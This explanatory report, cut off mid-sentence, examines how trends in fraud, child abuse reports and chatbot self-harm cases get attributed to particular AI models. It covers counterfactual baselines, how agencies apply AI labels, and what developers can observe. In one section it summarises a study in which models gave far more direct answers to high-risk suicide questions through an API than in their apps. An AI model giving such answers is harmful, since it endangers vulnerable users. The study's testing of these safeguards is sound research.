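# Attributing trends in real-world harm to a specific AI system or developer

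## What it means to attribute a harm trend to one AI system

Attributing a trend in harm to an AI system means estimating how much of a rise or fall in that harm would not have happened without the system. The harm may be money lost to fraud, break-ins to computer networks, suicides or outbreaks of disease. The systems are mostly general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks. People use these models through an app, through an API (which lets other software send requests to the model), or by downloading the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and running it themselves. A model's developer is the organisation that trained and released it, and a deployer is a company that builds or runs a product on it.

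Take a concrete case. Losses that people reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose 26% in 2025, to $20.877 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Suppose that millions of people used a certain chat model, model X, during that year. Did model X cause any of the rise? The question bundles together four claims, and each needs stronger evidence than the one above it:

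1. Harm rose.
2. People used AI in some of that harm.
3. AI caused harm that would not otherwise have happened.
4. Model X caused it.

Even the claim that harm rose needs some care, because the FBI counts complaints. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that these rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597. That is a 17% increase, and the average loss per complaint grew by about 7%. More fraud could explain these figures, but so could a greater willingness to report it. Reported losses are also a lagging indicator, because they are published well after the harm occurs. A scam from January 2025 first appeared in a public yearly total in April 2026.

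To show that people used AI, an investigator needs a trace such as an account log, a seized chat history or a cloned voice on a recording. That evidence doesn't establish that AI caused the harm. If a fraudster has a model translate a script that he would otherwise have pasted into a translation website, his victims may have lost no more money as a result. The FBI's 2025 report had a section on AI for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. That sum equals about a fifth of the year's rise in losses, but AI could have caused less, because some of those scams would have gone ahead without it, or more, because other victims never learned that a model wrote the messages they answered.

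A claim that AI, or model X, caused harm depends on what would have happened without it. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), how much of the damage from a biological or chemical attack could be attributed to AI would depend on how much AI sped up or strengthened the attacker, and on what the attacker would have done otherwise.

### Harm with the model, minus harm without it

Write H₁ for the harm in some place and period with model X available, and H₀ for the harm in the same place and period had model X not been available. The effect of the model is then

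effect = H₁ − H₀

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the same difference for a single unit, such as a patient, a school pupil or a country. It calls the impossibility of observing both terms for the same unit the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The United States of 2025 had model X, so an analyst can at best measure H₁. The other term, H₀, is the counterfactual baseline, an estimate of how much harm would have occurred without the model. A fuller record of 2025 would improve the measurement of H₁, but H₀ would remain unobserved.

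Holland describes two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that the unit would have stayed the same without the cause. Someone who flicks on a light switch believes they know what the room would look like with the switch off, because they saw it a second ago. That belief would be much less reliable if the light had been flickering by itself all evening, and fraud losses also fluctuate a good deal. The second is to give up on measuring the effect on a single unit and compare the averages of units with and without the cause. Both methods rest on assumptions that the analyst usually cannot test. The second is also hard to apply when a model goes on sale in most of the world on one day, because few units are left without it.

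Whichever way the analyst chooses, the main threat is a confounder, which is something else that affects both the exposure and the harm, or that changes at the same time as the exposure. Exposure is the amount of use or contact through which a harm could arise, such as conversations or users per week. Cryptocurrency could be one such confounder, since it figured in more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. If more people bought it in the year that model X spread, losses could have risen even if the model had no effect.

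Estimating what harm would have been without a model also requires saying what would have taken the model's place, because, as Holland insists, an effect is always relative to some other cause. Suppose that fraud losses in a country are $100 million. If only model X had been missing, losses would have been $97 million, because most fraudsters would have switched to a rival model (substitution). If there had been no general-purpose AI at all, losses would have been $80 million. It is then correct both that model X accounts for $3 million of the losses and that general-purpose AI accounts for $20 million.

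Published definitions of AI's contribution to harm use different baselines. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a survey of cases in which criminals and spies used its models, uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm was caused with AI than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for experiments with human subjects, uses existing public tools as the baseline, and these now include many AI models. The Anthropic risk report separates "marginal" risk, which is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from "absolute" risk, which is the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company kept both measures in its August 2026 edition. Reporting both is sensible because, if several developers sell models that fraudsters can use interchangeably,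 each can truthfully call its marginal contribution small even when AI as a whole does considerable damage.

### Why a safety case might cite harm statistics

A developer may claim that H₁ − H₀ is small as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. Suppose a developer releases a model partly because it expects the model to add little to fraud, since fraudsters already have equally good tools. No test before release can settle that, because it is an assumption about what fraudsters will do. Engineers in older industries keep a safety case up to date until the system is retired,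 and Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on AI for concentrating on the decision to deploy. Field statistics can help keep the argument current, because a rise in fraud after release gives the developer a reason to re-examine its assumption.

Makers of self-driving vehicles already have a formal version of this. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim in the safety case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that engineers can also tie indicators to assumptions, to check after deployment whether those assumptions are true in use. When a measurement crosses its threshold, engineers treat the claim as violated. But a claim can fail while its indicator still looks fine, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues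 (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. They add that UL 4600 requires leading indicators as well as lagging ones. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, can give warning before anyone is hurt.

This scheme does not work well for fraud losses. A carmaker counts crashes involving its own cars, but national fraud totals include losses from all fraud, whatever tools the fraudsters used. The claim about model X could therefore be true even if the total is above the threshold, or false even if it is below.

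There are also few yearly totals. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) turns readings into degrees of belief. After r good readings and s bad ones, the share of belief that stays uncommitted is 2/(r + s + 2). In the paper's example, a traffic cone detector found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which leaves 0.08% uncommitted. Three yearly fraud totals would leave 40%, even if all three were on the right side of the threshold.

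Anthropic uses a form of field history when it notes that attacks with chemical and biological weapons have so far been rare, with limited casualties, but it relies far more on tests of its models and safeguards. Deployers who want to check the same assumptions for their own products have less evidence because frontier developers do not currently give customers the safety cases for their models, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

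### What a count of AI-related cases is made of

The statistic that a developer or a critic is most likely to cite is a count of cases with an AI-related label, a mark on a complaint, report or record saying that AI was involved. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, observe that raw counts of incidents mix up at least three things: how much people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how readily people report it. Labelling deserves a term of its own, since a report can exist for years without anyone marking it as AI. The count is then a product:

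labelled count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that someone reports the harm × chance that someone labels the report as AI

Here is an invented example in which use doubles, labelling goes from 5% to 10%, and nothing else changes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the model | 100 million | 200 million | × 2 |
| Harms per conversation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | none |
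| Harms | 10,000 | 20,000 | × 2 |
| Share of harms reported | 20% | 20% | none |
| Share of those reports labelled as AI | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Labelled count | 100 | 400 | × 4 |

A newspaper could truthfully write that AI-related cases had quadrupled, even though harm has only doubled and a conversation with the model is no more dangerous than before. Someone who sees only the case counts, 100 and 400, cannot tell this situation from one in which use and labelling stayed the same and the model became four times as harmful.

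The identity assumes that every label is right. Suppose the same agency also receives 400,000 complaints in which AI played no part, and someone mislabels one in a thousand of them. That adds 400 false cases, as many as the true ones in the second year.

For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated some of these factors from public data. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news reports, rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. They estimated that conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it grew only about 1.7 times, while conversations in which users sought support on the subject grew about threefold. By these estimates, harm per support conversation fell by almost half while the database count rose sixfold, which shows how far the two trends can diverge. The harm estimate relies heavily on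 extrapolating figures from one developer, OpenAI, to all chatbots, and their own calculation gives a probability of only 59% that use rose while harm per use fell.

Fraud is harder to attribute. Under the same framework, deepfake scams and cyberattacks are both "unclassifiable" because attackers do not disclose what they use and failed attempts go unreported.

Reporting rates are not much better known. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that true losses in 2025 were $148.2 billion, over seven times the sum reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). But the estimate builds on the FBI's data, and its multiplier for AI-enabled fraud ($6.3 billion against $893 million) is nearly the same as for the total, so it cannot show whether victims of AI-enabled scams report the crime more or less often than other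 victims.

An analyst who knew all four factors would still not know the model's effect, because the identity does not include the baseline H₀. Multiplying exposure by harm per unit of exposure gives the harm in which the model played a part, including harm that would have happened anyway.

### From a use of the model to a published figure

Suppose a fraudster uses model X to write messages for a fake investment scheme. Several people or organizations handle the case before it becomes part of a statistic, and information about the model is lost in the process.

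1. The fraudster types a request. If he uses the developer's own app, the developer can log the account, the time, the text and the version of the model. If he has downloaded the weights and runs them on his own machine, the developer has nothing.

2. Other companies may stand between him and the developer. One may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a special purpose) and another may have built it into a product. The result does not come apart cleanly into its original components, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue, so it is hard to say whose contribution produced a given behaviour. From here on "model X" may no longer be an exact description.

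3. He copies the messages into a chat app and sends them. The harm now takes place outside the service on which he used the model, which makes it off-platform harm. This is where most of the information goes, since ordinary text seldom carries any sign of the model that produced it.

4. The victim pays, finds out weeks or months later, and complains to the police, to a bank or to nobody. The complaint describes what the victim saw: a profile, some messages, a payment.

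5. Someone decides whether to label the complaint as AI-related. It may be the victim guessing from the style of the messages, or an official going by a keyword. Neither has the log from the first step.

6. An agency adds up the complaints by year and type of crime. A total for "AI-related fraud" identifies a technology, and any product names that victims wrote down stay behind in the individual files.

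The developer's records cover only the model and the agency's cover only the loss, and usually no case number, account name or other identifier appears in both.

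## How a harm comes to be counted as AI-related

Anyone who publishes a figure for AI-related crime must decide which cases to mark as AI-related. The FBI relies largely on what victims mention, the main American hotline for online child abuse relies on technology companies to tick a box, and incident databases rely on journalists. These choices can affect the figure more than changes in crime do. In 2025, a setting in one company's scanning software nearly quadrupled the hotline's national total of AI-related cases.

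### From a complaint to the FBI's AI total

The victim of the fake investment scheme described earlier fills in a form on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In a brochure about the centre, the FBI advises victims to keep emails, receipts and details that the criminals used, such as bank accounts, websites and phone numbers. An investigator can trace a bank account, but nothing on this list would identify a language model, so her complaint will probably contain nothing about AI unless she brings it up herself.

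According to the appendices of the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, analysts at the centre review complaints "as appropriate" and assign details such as a crime type and an adjusted loss. A complaint can also carry a descriptor, which marks the medium or tool behind the crime. The "AI related" descriptor, new in 2025, applies when the "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Nobody has to establish that the fraudster used AI or which model they used. The FBI does not explain whether an analyst finds the reference by reading or software finds it by keyword.

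By that definition, 22,364 complaints were AI-related in 2025, accounting for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of reported losses. The FBI's chapter on AI describes how criminals clone voices and generate scripts, but it names no AI product. In its pages on ransomware (malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until someone pays), the FBI ranks the ten most reported variants by name, with Akira at the top. Ransomware gangs usually leave a note so that the victim knows whom to pay, whereas a fraudster has no reason to mention using a chatbot.

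### Missed cases and mistaken labels

A fraud victim may be unable to tell that AI was involved. According to the FBI, fraudsters use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target. Each victim sees only their own conversation and is unlikely to run it through a text detector. A cloned voice or fake celebrity video is easier to recognise, at least after the money is gone, so those cases are probably labelled AI-related more often than cases involving AI-written text.

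Whether a complaint mentions AI also seems to depend on the victim's age. AI comes up in 2.7% of complaints from people under 18 and in 1.6% of those from people aged 60 and over. Some of that gap may come from the crimes each group suffers, since minors most often report extortion and older people phishing. But younger victims may also be quicker to think AI was involved, which would produce the same pattern.

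The FBI believes that its count misses a lot. It notes that losses in investment complaints with a reported AI connection came to $632 million, out of more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from those two numbers. The FBI would see the same 7% share if fraudsters used AI in 7% of investment scams and every victim noticed. Some press coverage erred in the other direction. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, though the FBI's label means only that a complaint mentioned AI.

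Victims may mention AI in a complaint even if the criminal did not use it. Someone who put her savings into a fake "AI trading bot" will mention AI even if the fraudsters wrote every message by hand and the bot never existed. Another victim may report that he asked a chatbot whether the website was genuine. A third may assume that a stranger with such good English must have been using ChatGPT. Complaints like the first could distort the dollar total the most, because investment scams make up 71% of the AI-labelled losses and the FBI does not separate complaints in which criminals used AI from those in which they only claimed to offer it.

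Both kinds of error fit into one equation. Let p be the true share of complaints in which criminals used AI, s the chance that such a complaint gets the label, and f the chance that any other complaint gets it. The labelled share L is then

L = s·p + f·(1 − p), which gives p = (L − f) / (s − f)

The FBI's figures give L, which is 2.2%, but neither s nor f. Here is the true share for a few guesses.

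| | Half of true cases get the label (s = 50%) | One in ten gets it (s = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mistaken labels (f = 0) | 4.4% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 other complaints mislabelled | 2.5% | 14% |
| 1 in 50 other complaints mislabelled | 0.5% | 2.7% |

The 22,364 labels could therefore correspond to anywhere from about 4,600 to about 224,000 complaints that really involved AI. The low end is extreme, since it would require nine in ten labels to be wrong. The count is more likely to be too low, because AI-written text easily goes unnoticed. But it is a guaranteed minimum only if missed cases outnumber mistaken labels, and the FBI has not published a check of that, such as a second reading of a random sample.

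The FBI's breakdown of AI references by crime type covers 26 types and 13,496 complaints, which leaves 8,868 of the 22,364 unaccounted for. This gap is odd because the FBI's own rules make a descriptor available only after someone has selected a crime type. The overlap between AI and cryptocurrency is also given as 7,623 complaints in the chapter on AI but 8,712 in the chapter on cryptocurrency. The FBI warns that such data can change as investigations proceed, which may explain part of this. These inconsistencies are a reason for caution when comparing, for example, AI-labelled romance scams from one year to the next.

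That overlap also makes cryptocurrency an even more serious confounder for AI-labelled losses than for fraud as a whole. Cryptocurrency was involved in 54% of all reported losses, but in 74% or 83% of AI-labelled losses, depending on which overlap figure is right.

These figures don't show a trend yet, because the FBI did not record the AI descriptor in 2023 or 2024. The FBI warned in 2024 that criminals were using generative AI for financial fraud, so the earlier figure was not zero. A second year of data won't do much to establish a trend either, because a rise could come from more AI use by criminals, more suspicion among victims, or analysts getting used to the new descriptor. Millions of people have now read that AI scams cost Americans $893 million, and some of those who lose money in 2026 will mention AI because of it.

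### How one company's scans became a national trend

Congress set up the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) to take tips about child sexual abuse and share them with the police. More than 99% of the reports to its CyberTipline come from technology companies, which must by law report abuse material they become aware of. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Taken at face value, these figures show a 22-fold increase from 2024 to 2025.

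About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from a single account, Amazon AI Services. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) explained that it had created the account to report what it finds when it scans data for AI projects. Before the company trains a model on images from the public web, it checks them using hashing, in which software turns each picture into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. Some systems also accept near matches, so someone has to choose how close a match must be. A looser threshold catches more abuse material but also flags more innocent pictures.

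Amazon used a loose standard for flagging suspected child sex abuse material. A spokesperson called it "over-inclusive" and said it produced a high percentage of false positives, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon staff reviewed the 1,098,047 reports, judged 99.60% to be false positives, retracted 1,093,671 and kept 4,376. Even these 4,376 have little to do with harm from AI. The database that Amazon matched against contains images of real victims, and the company told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The images were already on the web, and AI was only the reason Amazon searched for them.

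A report to NCMEC counts as AI-related when the company filing it ticks a checkbox marked "Generative AI". The instructions for NCMEC's reporting software say the box is for files believed to be AI-generated, but Pfefferkorn, who studies such reports at Stanford, explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for many reasons. A company may have found old abuse images in its training data, or a user may have asked a chatbot for new ones or uploaded a known image to it. Unless the company adds a note, these reports all look the same. NCMEC told her that Amazon's reports included neither the files nor their hashes.

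In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. The public misread the figure for half a year. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper ran a correction the next day saying that the number also covered attempts to create material. That explanation was still wrong for the 380,000 reports filed by Amazon, almost four-fifths of the total. The press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

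What is left of the trend without Amazon depends on how one takes the company out.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 67,000 | 1,500,000 | × 22 |
| Without Amazon's scans in 2025 | 67,000 | 402,000 | × 6 |
| Without Amazon's scans in either year | 36,000 | 402,000 | × 11 |

The last row uses Pfefferkorn's figure of 30,759 reports filed by Amazon AI Services in 2024. If they all carried the AI label, they made up almost half of that year's total, and it would be wrong to subtract Amazon's reports from 2025 alone. Adding back the 4,376 confirmed images barely changes the results. AI-related reports did rise steeply, perhaps sixfold, perhaps elevenfold. But if Amazon had checked its matches before reporting them, the 2025 total would have been about 406,000. The loose threshold and the lack of checking made the national total 3.7 times as large.

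### What the other reports contain

NCMEC has sorted most of the remaining reports into categories. It gives each figure as a minimum.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Users who applied AI tools to an abuse file, without a text prompt | 145,000 | 44% |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to know what | 133,000 | 40% |
| Users who tried to generate material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 | 9% |
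| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000 | 4% |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated material | 7,000 | 2% |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 1% |

The categories in the table add up to 330,000, about 70,000 short of the 402,000 that remain after subtracting Amazon's reports, and the gap looks too large to be rounding. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a combined figure of 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse material, which matches the sum of three of the categories. Most of that figure is the 145,000 at the top of the table. NCMEC elsewhere describes that group as users who "engage or alter" an abuse file with AI, which could cover someone who uploads an existing image to a chatbot and gets a refusal. Only the 7,000 clearly involve finished AI-generated material.

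The breakdown above, which NCMEC published in March 2026, includes 182,000 reports of users misusing AI, so the problem is not tiny. Two months earlier, Pfefferkorn had written that reports of AI-generated abuse material were "very low-volume". She was relying on an NCMEC official, who had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". The official may have had only training data in mind.

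Much of the remainder also comes from a few companies. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI filed 75,000 of the 105,000 AI-related reports that did not come from Amazon. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, filed more than 135,000 reports of all kinds in 2025 and another 127,000 by 22 April 2026, according to Fernández (2026), its head of government affairs for the Americas. He does not say how many carried the AI label. If nearly all of xAI's 2025 reports did, they and OpenAI's 75,000 would make up about half of the remainder. The jump in 2026 does not necessarily mean more abuse. By January, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users after NCMEC complained about missing details, and some of these may have been counted twice.

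A company that scans everything and reports every match will look worse than one that never checks, which is a serious problem for anyone comparing developers. Pfefferkorn worried that people would think Amazon's AI products were unusually prone to generating abuse material, when the company had been trying to keep such material out of its models. Amazon has said it knows of no case in which one of its models generated any.

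The reporting system produced hundreds of thousands of AI labels on reports without AI-generated content, yet companies did not label most of the files that NCMEC judged to be AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff marked more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. Companies marked about 11,000, although the form had offered them the option since October 2023.

The 2026 figures will also be hard to interpret. After a Senate inquiry, Amazon began having people check its matches from the public web before reporting them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). AI-related reports could therefore fall by about a million in 2026 even if offenders behave as before, and readers could easily credit the drop to better safeguards in AI models. A reporting rule has already had a large effect on another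 of the hotline's counts. Online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, an increase that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes to a law that made such reports compulsory.

A clear definition of a report with a "generative AI nexus" would help, and in June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff asked NCMEC for one. He also asked for separate yearly counts of three things that the current total combines: tips in which a member of the public mentions a chatbot, company reports that contain or arise from a chatbot conversation, and reports about AI-generated images (Ossoff, 2026). With those counts, an analyst could at least check whether all three have been rising. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had begun rebuilding its reporting system and expected the work to take several years. It said the new system would allow more detail, but that companies would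 still decide what to include.

### Counts built from news stories

Two public databases count AI incidents of every kind, from fake videos of politicians to chatbots that encourage self-harm. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database from submitted news articles. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find news stories and group them into events. Both have grown quickly. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), published in *TIME*, reported that incidents such as deepfake scams and chatbot-induced delusions had been rising steadily.

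An entry in such a database can represent one harm, many or none. Mengesha and colleagues examined why the number of entries matching chatbots and self-harm rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides. Of the twelve in 2025, six concerned individual people, and three described safety tests in which testers got a chatbot to give a harmful answer and nobody was hurt. The other three were composite stories, such as one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users were affected. When the researchers counted harms instead of entries, the composites raised the 2025 figure to between 10,014 and 110,025.

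| How one counts | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Cases of individual people | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Estimated harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | × 5,000 to × 55,000 |

All three rows come from the same database, and someone could cite any of them as the growth in chatbot harm. The middle row is the most useful for following a trend because it compares similar cases, but there are only eight of them. The OECD's count is broader still because it includes hazards, which are dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

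Duplicates can push these counts up. Fifty articles about one scam should make one entry, but when a court hearing eight months later produces articles with new details, an editor or a program may mistake them for a new event. Editors and programs also sometimes merge two similar scams from the same week into one entry, which lowers the count.

Which harms are counted also depends on what journalists choose to write about. Mengesha and colleagues note that the databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or diffuse harms. A finance worker who sends millions to a deepfake of his boss makes the news around the world, while a pensioner in Jakarta who loses $400 to a chatbot posing as a bank clerk probably does not. A constant bias would barely distort a trend, because a database that always caught one harm in a thousand would still show harm doubling. But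 press interest in AI has not been constant since 2022. Once a kind of story becomes familiar, reporters look for more examples and victims know whom to contact.

Reporting delays distort the counts for the most recent years. A suicide may become news only when the family sues, a year or more after the death. If a database files the case under the date of the death, the count for the latest year will be too low at first and rise as more cases are reported. If it uses the date of the article, a cluster of lawsuits will look like a sudden increase in deaths.

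Entries in these databases often identify the product, which is one advantage over the FBI's total. An analyst could count entries per developer, but the count would partly reflect how well known each developer is. A story about ChatGPT interests more readers than one about an obscure app built on an open-weight derivative, a modified copy of a model whose weights anyone can download. A journalist who does cover the app may never find out which model it used.

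### The channels side by side

| | Who reports | Who applies the AI label, and on what evidence | Does the public record name a product? | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints | Victims and people acting for them | The FBI, if the complaint mentions AI | No | Probably too low, but includes cases in which AI was only the bait |
| NCMEC reports | Technology companies, and a few members of the public | Mostly the reporting company, through one checkbox | No, but NCMEC publishes counts by reporting company | Far too high in 2025; follows how companies scan |
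| NCMEC file labels | The same | NCMEC staff, after assessing the image or video | No | Probably too low, since convincing fakes can pass as real |
| AI Incident Database | Journalists, through people who submit articles | Editors, from the articles | Often | Far too low in total; rises too fast when press interest grows |
| OECD monitor | Journalists | Software, from the articles | Sometimes | The same, and it also counts dangers that have hurt nobody |

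Mandatory reports by developers and clinical records are separate channels with their own rules. Adding up counts from different channels would be wrong because the same case can appear in several of them. For example, the FBI's complaint centre passed more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to NCMEC in 2025, and any of these could also have been reported in a newspaper.

Where a company's name appears, it means something different in each channel. In NCMEC's data, it identifies the company that noticed and reported something, while in a news database it usually identifies the company whose product the victim, a lawyer or a journalist blamed.

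## What a developer can see and what it must report

A fraud complaint rarely names a model, so an investigator might turn to the developer's records. Depending on how the user reached the model, the developer may have the whole conversation and an email address, or nothing at all. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states now require developers to report serious incidents, but a developer can only report an incident if it finds out that its model was involved.

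### Seven routes to one model

Suppose people can reach model X by every route in use today. The table shows the usual arrangement for each route, though contracts differ and companies often change their terms.

| Route | Does the developer see the prompts? | Does it know the end user? | Does it learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Yes, for as long as it keeps them | An account, perhaps under a false name | Only if the user mentions it |
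| API, sold directly | Usually, for a limited time | It knows the business customer | Only if the customer passes it on |
| API, resold by a cloud company | Usually not | No | No |
| API customer whose data is not retained | Only while the model is answering | No | No |
| Classified network or customer's own machines | No | No | Only if the customer passes it on |
| Downloaded weights | No | No | No |
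| Open-weight derivative | No, and it may not know that the copy exists | No | No |

A direct API customer may have many users of its own. If a company runs a homework helper for 200,000 pupils, the developer sees one customer with a lot of traffic. Some developers let customers attach a code for each end user, so that one pupil can be blocked without cutting off the others. But only the customer can match the code to a person.

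Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to models that other companies trained. They typically run the model on their own machines and keep the prompts there, so the developer learns little more than how much customers used it. Under some arrangements, however, the requests go to the developer. If anyone monitors these customers for abuse, it is usually the cloud company, which may not know what the developer has seen elsewhere.

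Hospitals, banks and other customers with sensitive data can often arrange for the developer not to store prompts or answers. Software can still check each request as it arrives, and the developer may keep a record that something was flagged. Not storing conversations protects patients and account holders, but the developer then can't go back and read a conversation if a victim comes forward months later.

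If the weights are public, the developer may know how many times people have downloaded them, but that is a poor measure of exposure, because one copy can serve a million people or go unused. Modified copies are even harder to track, because whoever makes one can republish it under a new name.

A developer can therefore measure exposure on the first two routes, partly on a few others, and not at all on the rest. Its published rates of harm per million conversations normally cover conversations in its own app.

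### The school in Minab

Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

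Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

That answer is plausible for a military system. The Pentagon and Palantir probably hold whatever logs exist, and Anthropic could read them only with permission. The logs might show whether Claude summarised the intelligence on the building or helped to rank it as a target, but not what would have happened without Claude. An analyst working from the same outdated intelligence might have approved the same strike. But the military might not have been able to process 1,000 targets in a day without AI, and a slower campaign would have left more time for someone to notice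 a school among the targets.

### The same model can answer differently by another route

A developer that sees only its own app might assume that the model behaves much the same elsewhere. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with questions about suicide. In March 2026 they asked five models 30 questions, each 100 times through the public website and 100 times through an API, for a total of 30,000 answers. For the API they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product normally places before the user's message. Clinicians had already rated the risk of answering each question directly, from very low to very high.

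Software then judged whether each answer was direct, meaning it gave specific information on the question, or whether it refused, deflected or stayed general. The software agreed with human raters on 289 of 300 sampled answers. Overall, 77.4% of API answers were direct, against 62.2% in the apps. The gap was widest for the risky questions. The models answered 80.1% of high-risk questions directly through the API and 48.4% in the apps. For very-high-risk questions, the figures were 24.8% and 4.6%.

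These averages combine models that behaved in very different ways. Adding up the results for the six very-high-risk questions, most of which concern how to make an attempt more lethal, gives this:

| Model | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 14.3% |
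| GPT-5.3 | 0.2% | 5.8% |

Claude appeared the most cautious of the five models when tested through the apps, but the least cautious when tested through the APIs. GPT-5.3, by contrast, was slightly more forthcoming in ChatGPT than through the API. The ranking is fragile because nearly all the differences come from three of the six questions. The models refused the other three every time, except for three answers from Gemini.

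A direct answer is also only a rough sign of danger. About two-thirds of the direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions included a referral to a crisis line or a professional. Cautious answers can be bad too. When asked simply what advice it had for someone with suicidal thoughts, Grok answered directly every time through the API but never in its app.

Most products built on an API add their own instructions, so Cantor and colleagues expect them to fall between the two columns. They give the example of a child who confides in a video game character when the game's maker has built no response to a crisis. Newer versions have replaced most of the models tested, and the percentages will have changed. But the study is good evidence against applying a harm rate measured on one route to another. If a developer finds one dangerous answer per million conversations in its app, it cannot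 multiply that rate by its API traffic to estimate the number of dangerous answers there.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. If a developer's customers move from its app to products built on its API, the amount of harm could change even though the model has not.

### Why a conversation rarely leads to a victim, or a victim to a conversation

Even in its own app, a developer sees what people ask for but seldom what they do with the output. A message that invites someone to invest looks much the same whether the fund is real or fake. Suppose 100,000 users ask for such a message, and 500 of them are fraudsters. Software that flags 90% of the fraudsters and 1% of the other users would flag 450 fraudsters and 995 honest users. Fewer than a third of the flagged accounts would belong to fraudsters, and the developer still would not know which fraudsters had taken anyone's money.

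Conversations about suicide leave a similar gap in what the developer can see. A user who writes about wanting to die and never returns may have died, recovered, lost interest in the app or moved to a competitor's, and the developer cannot tell which. A user who does return may never mention an attempt.

Going from the victim to the conversation is no easier. The woman who lost her savings to the fake investment scheme has the fraudster's messages on her phone. To find out whether model X wrote them, someone would have to search the developer's logs for the text. That works only if:

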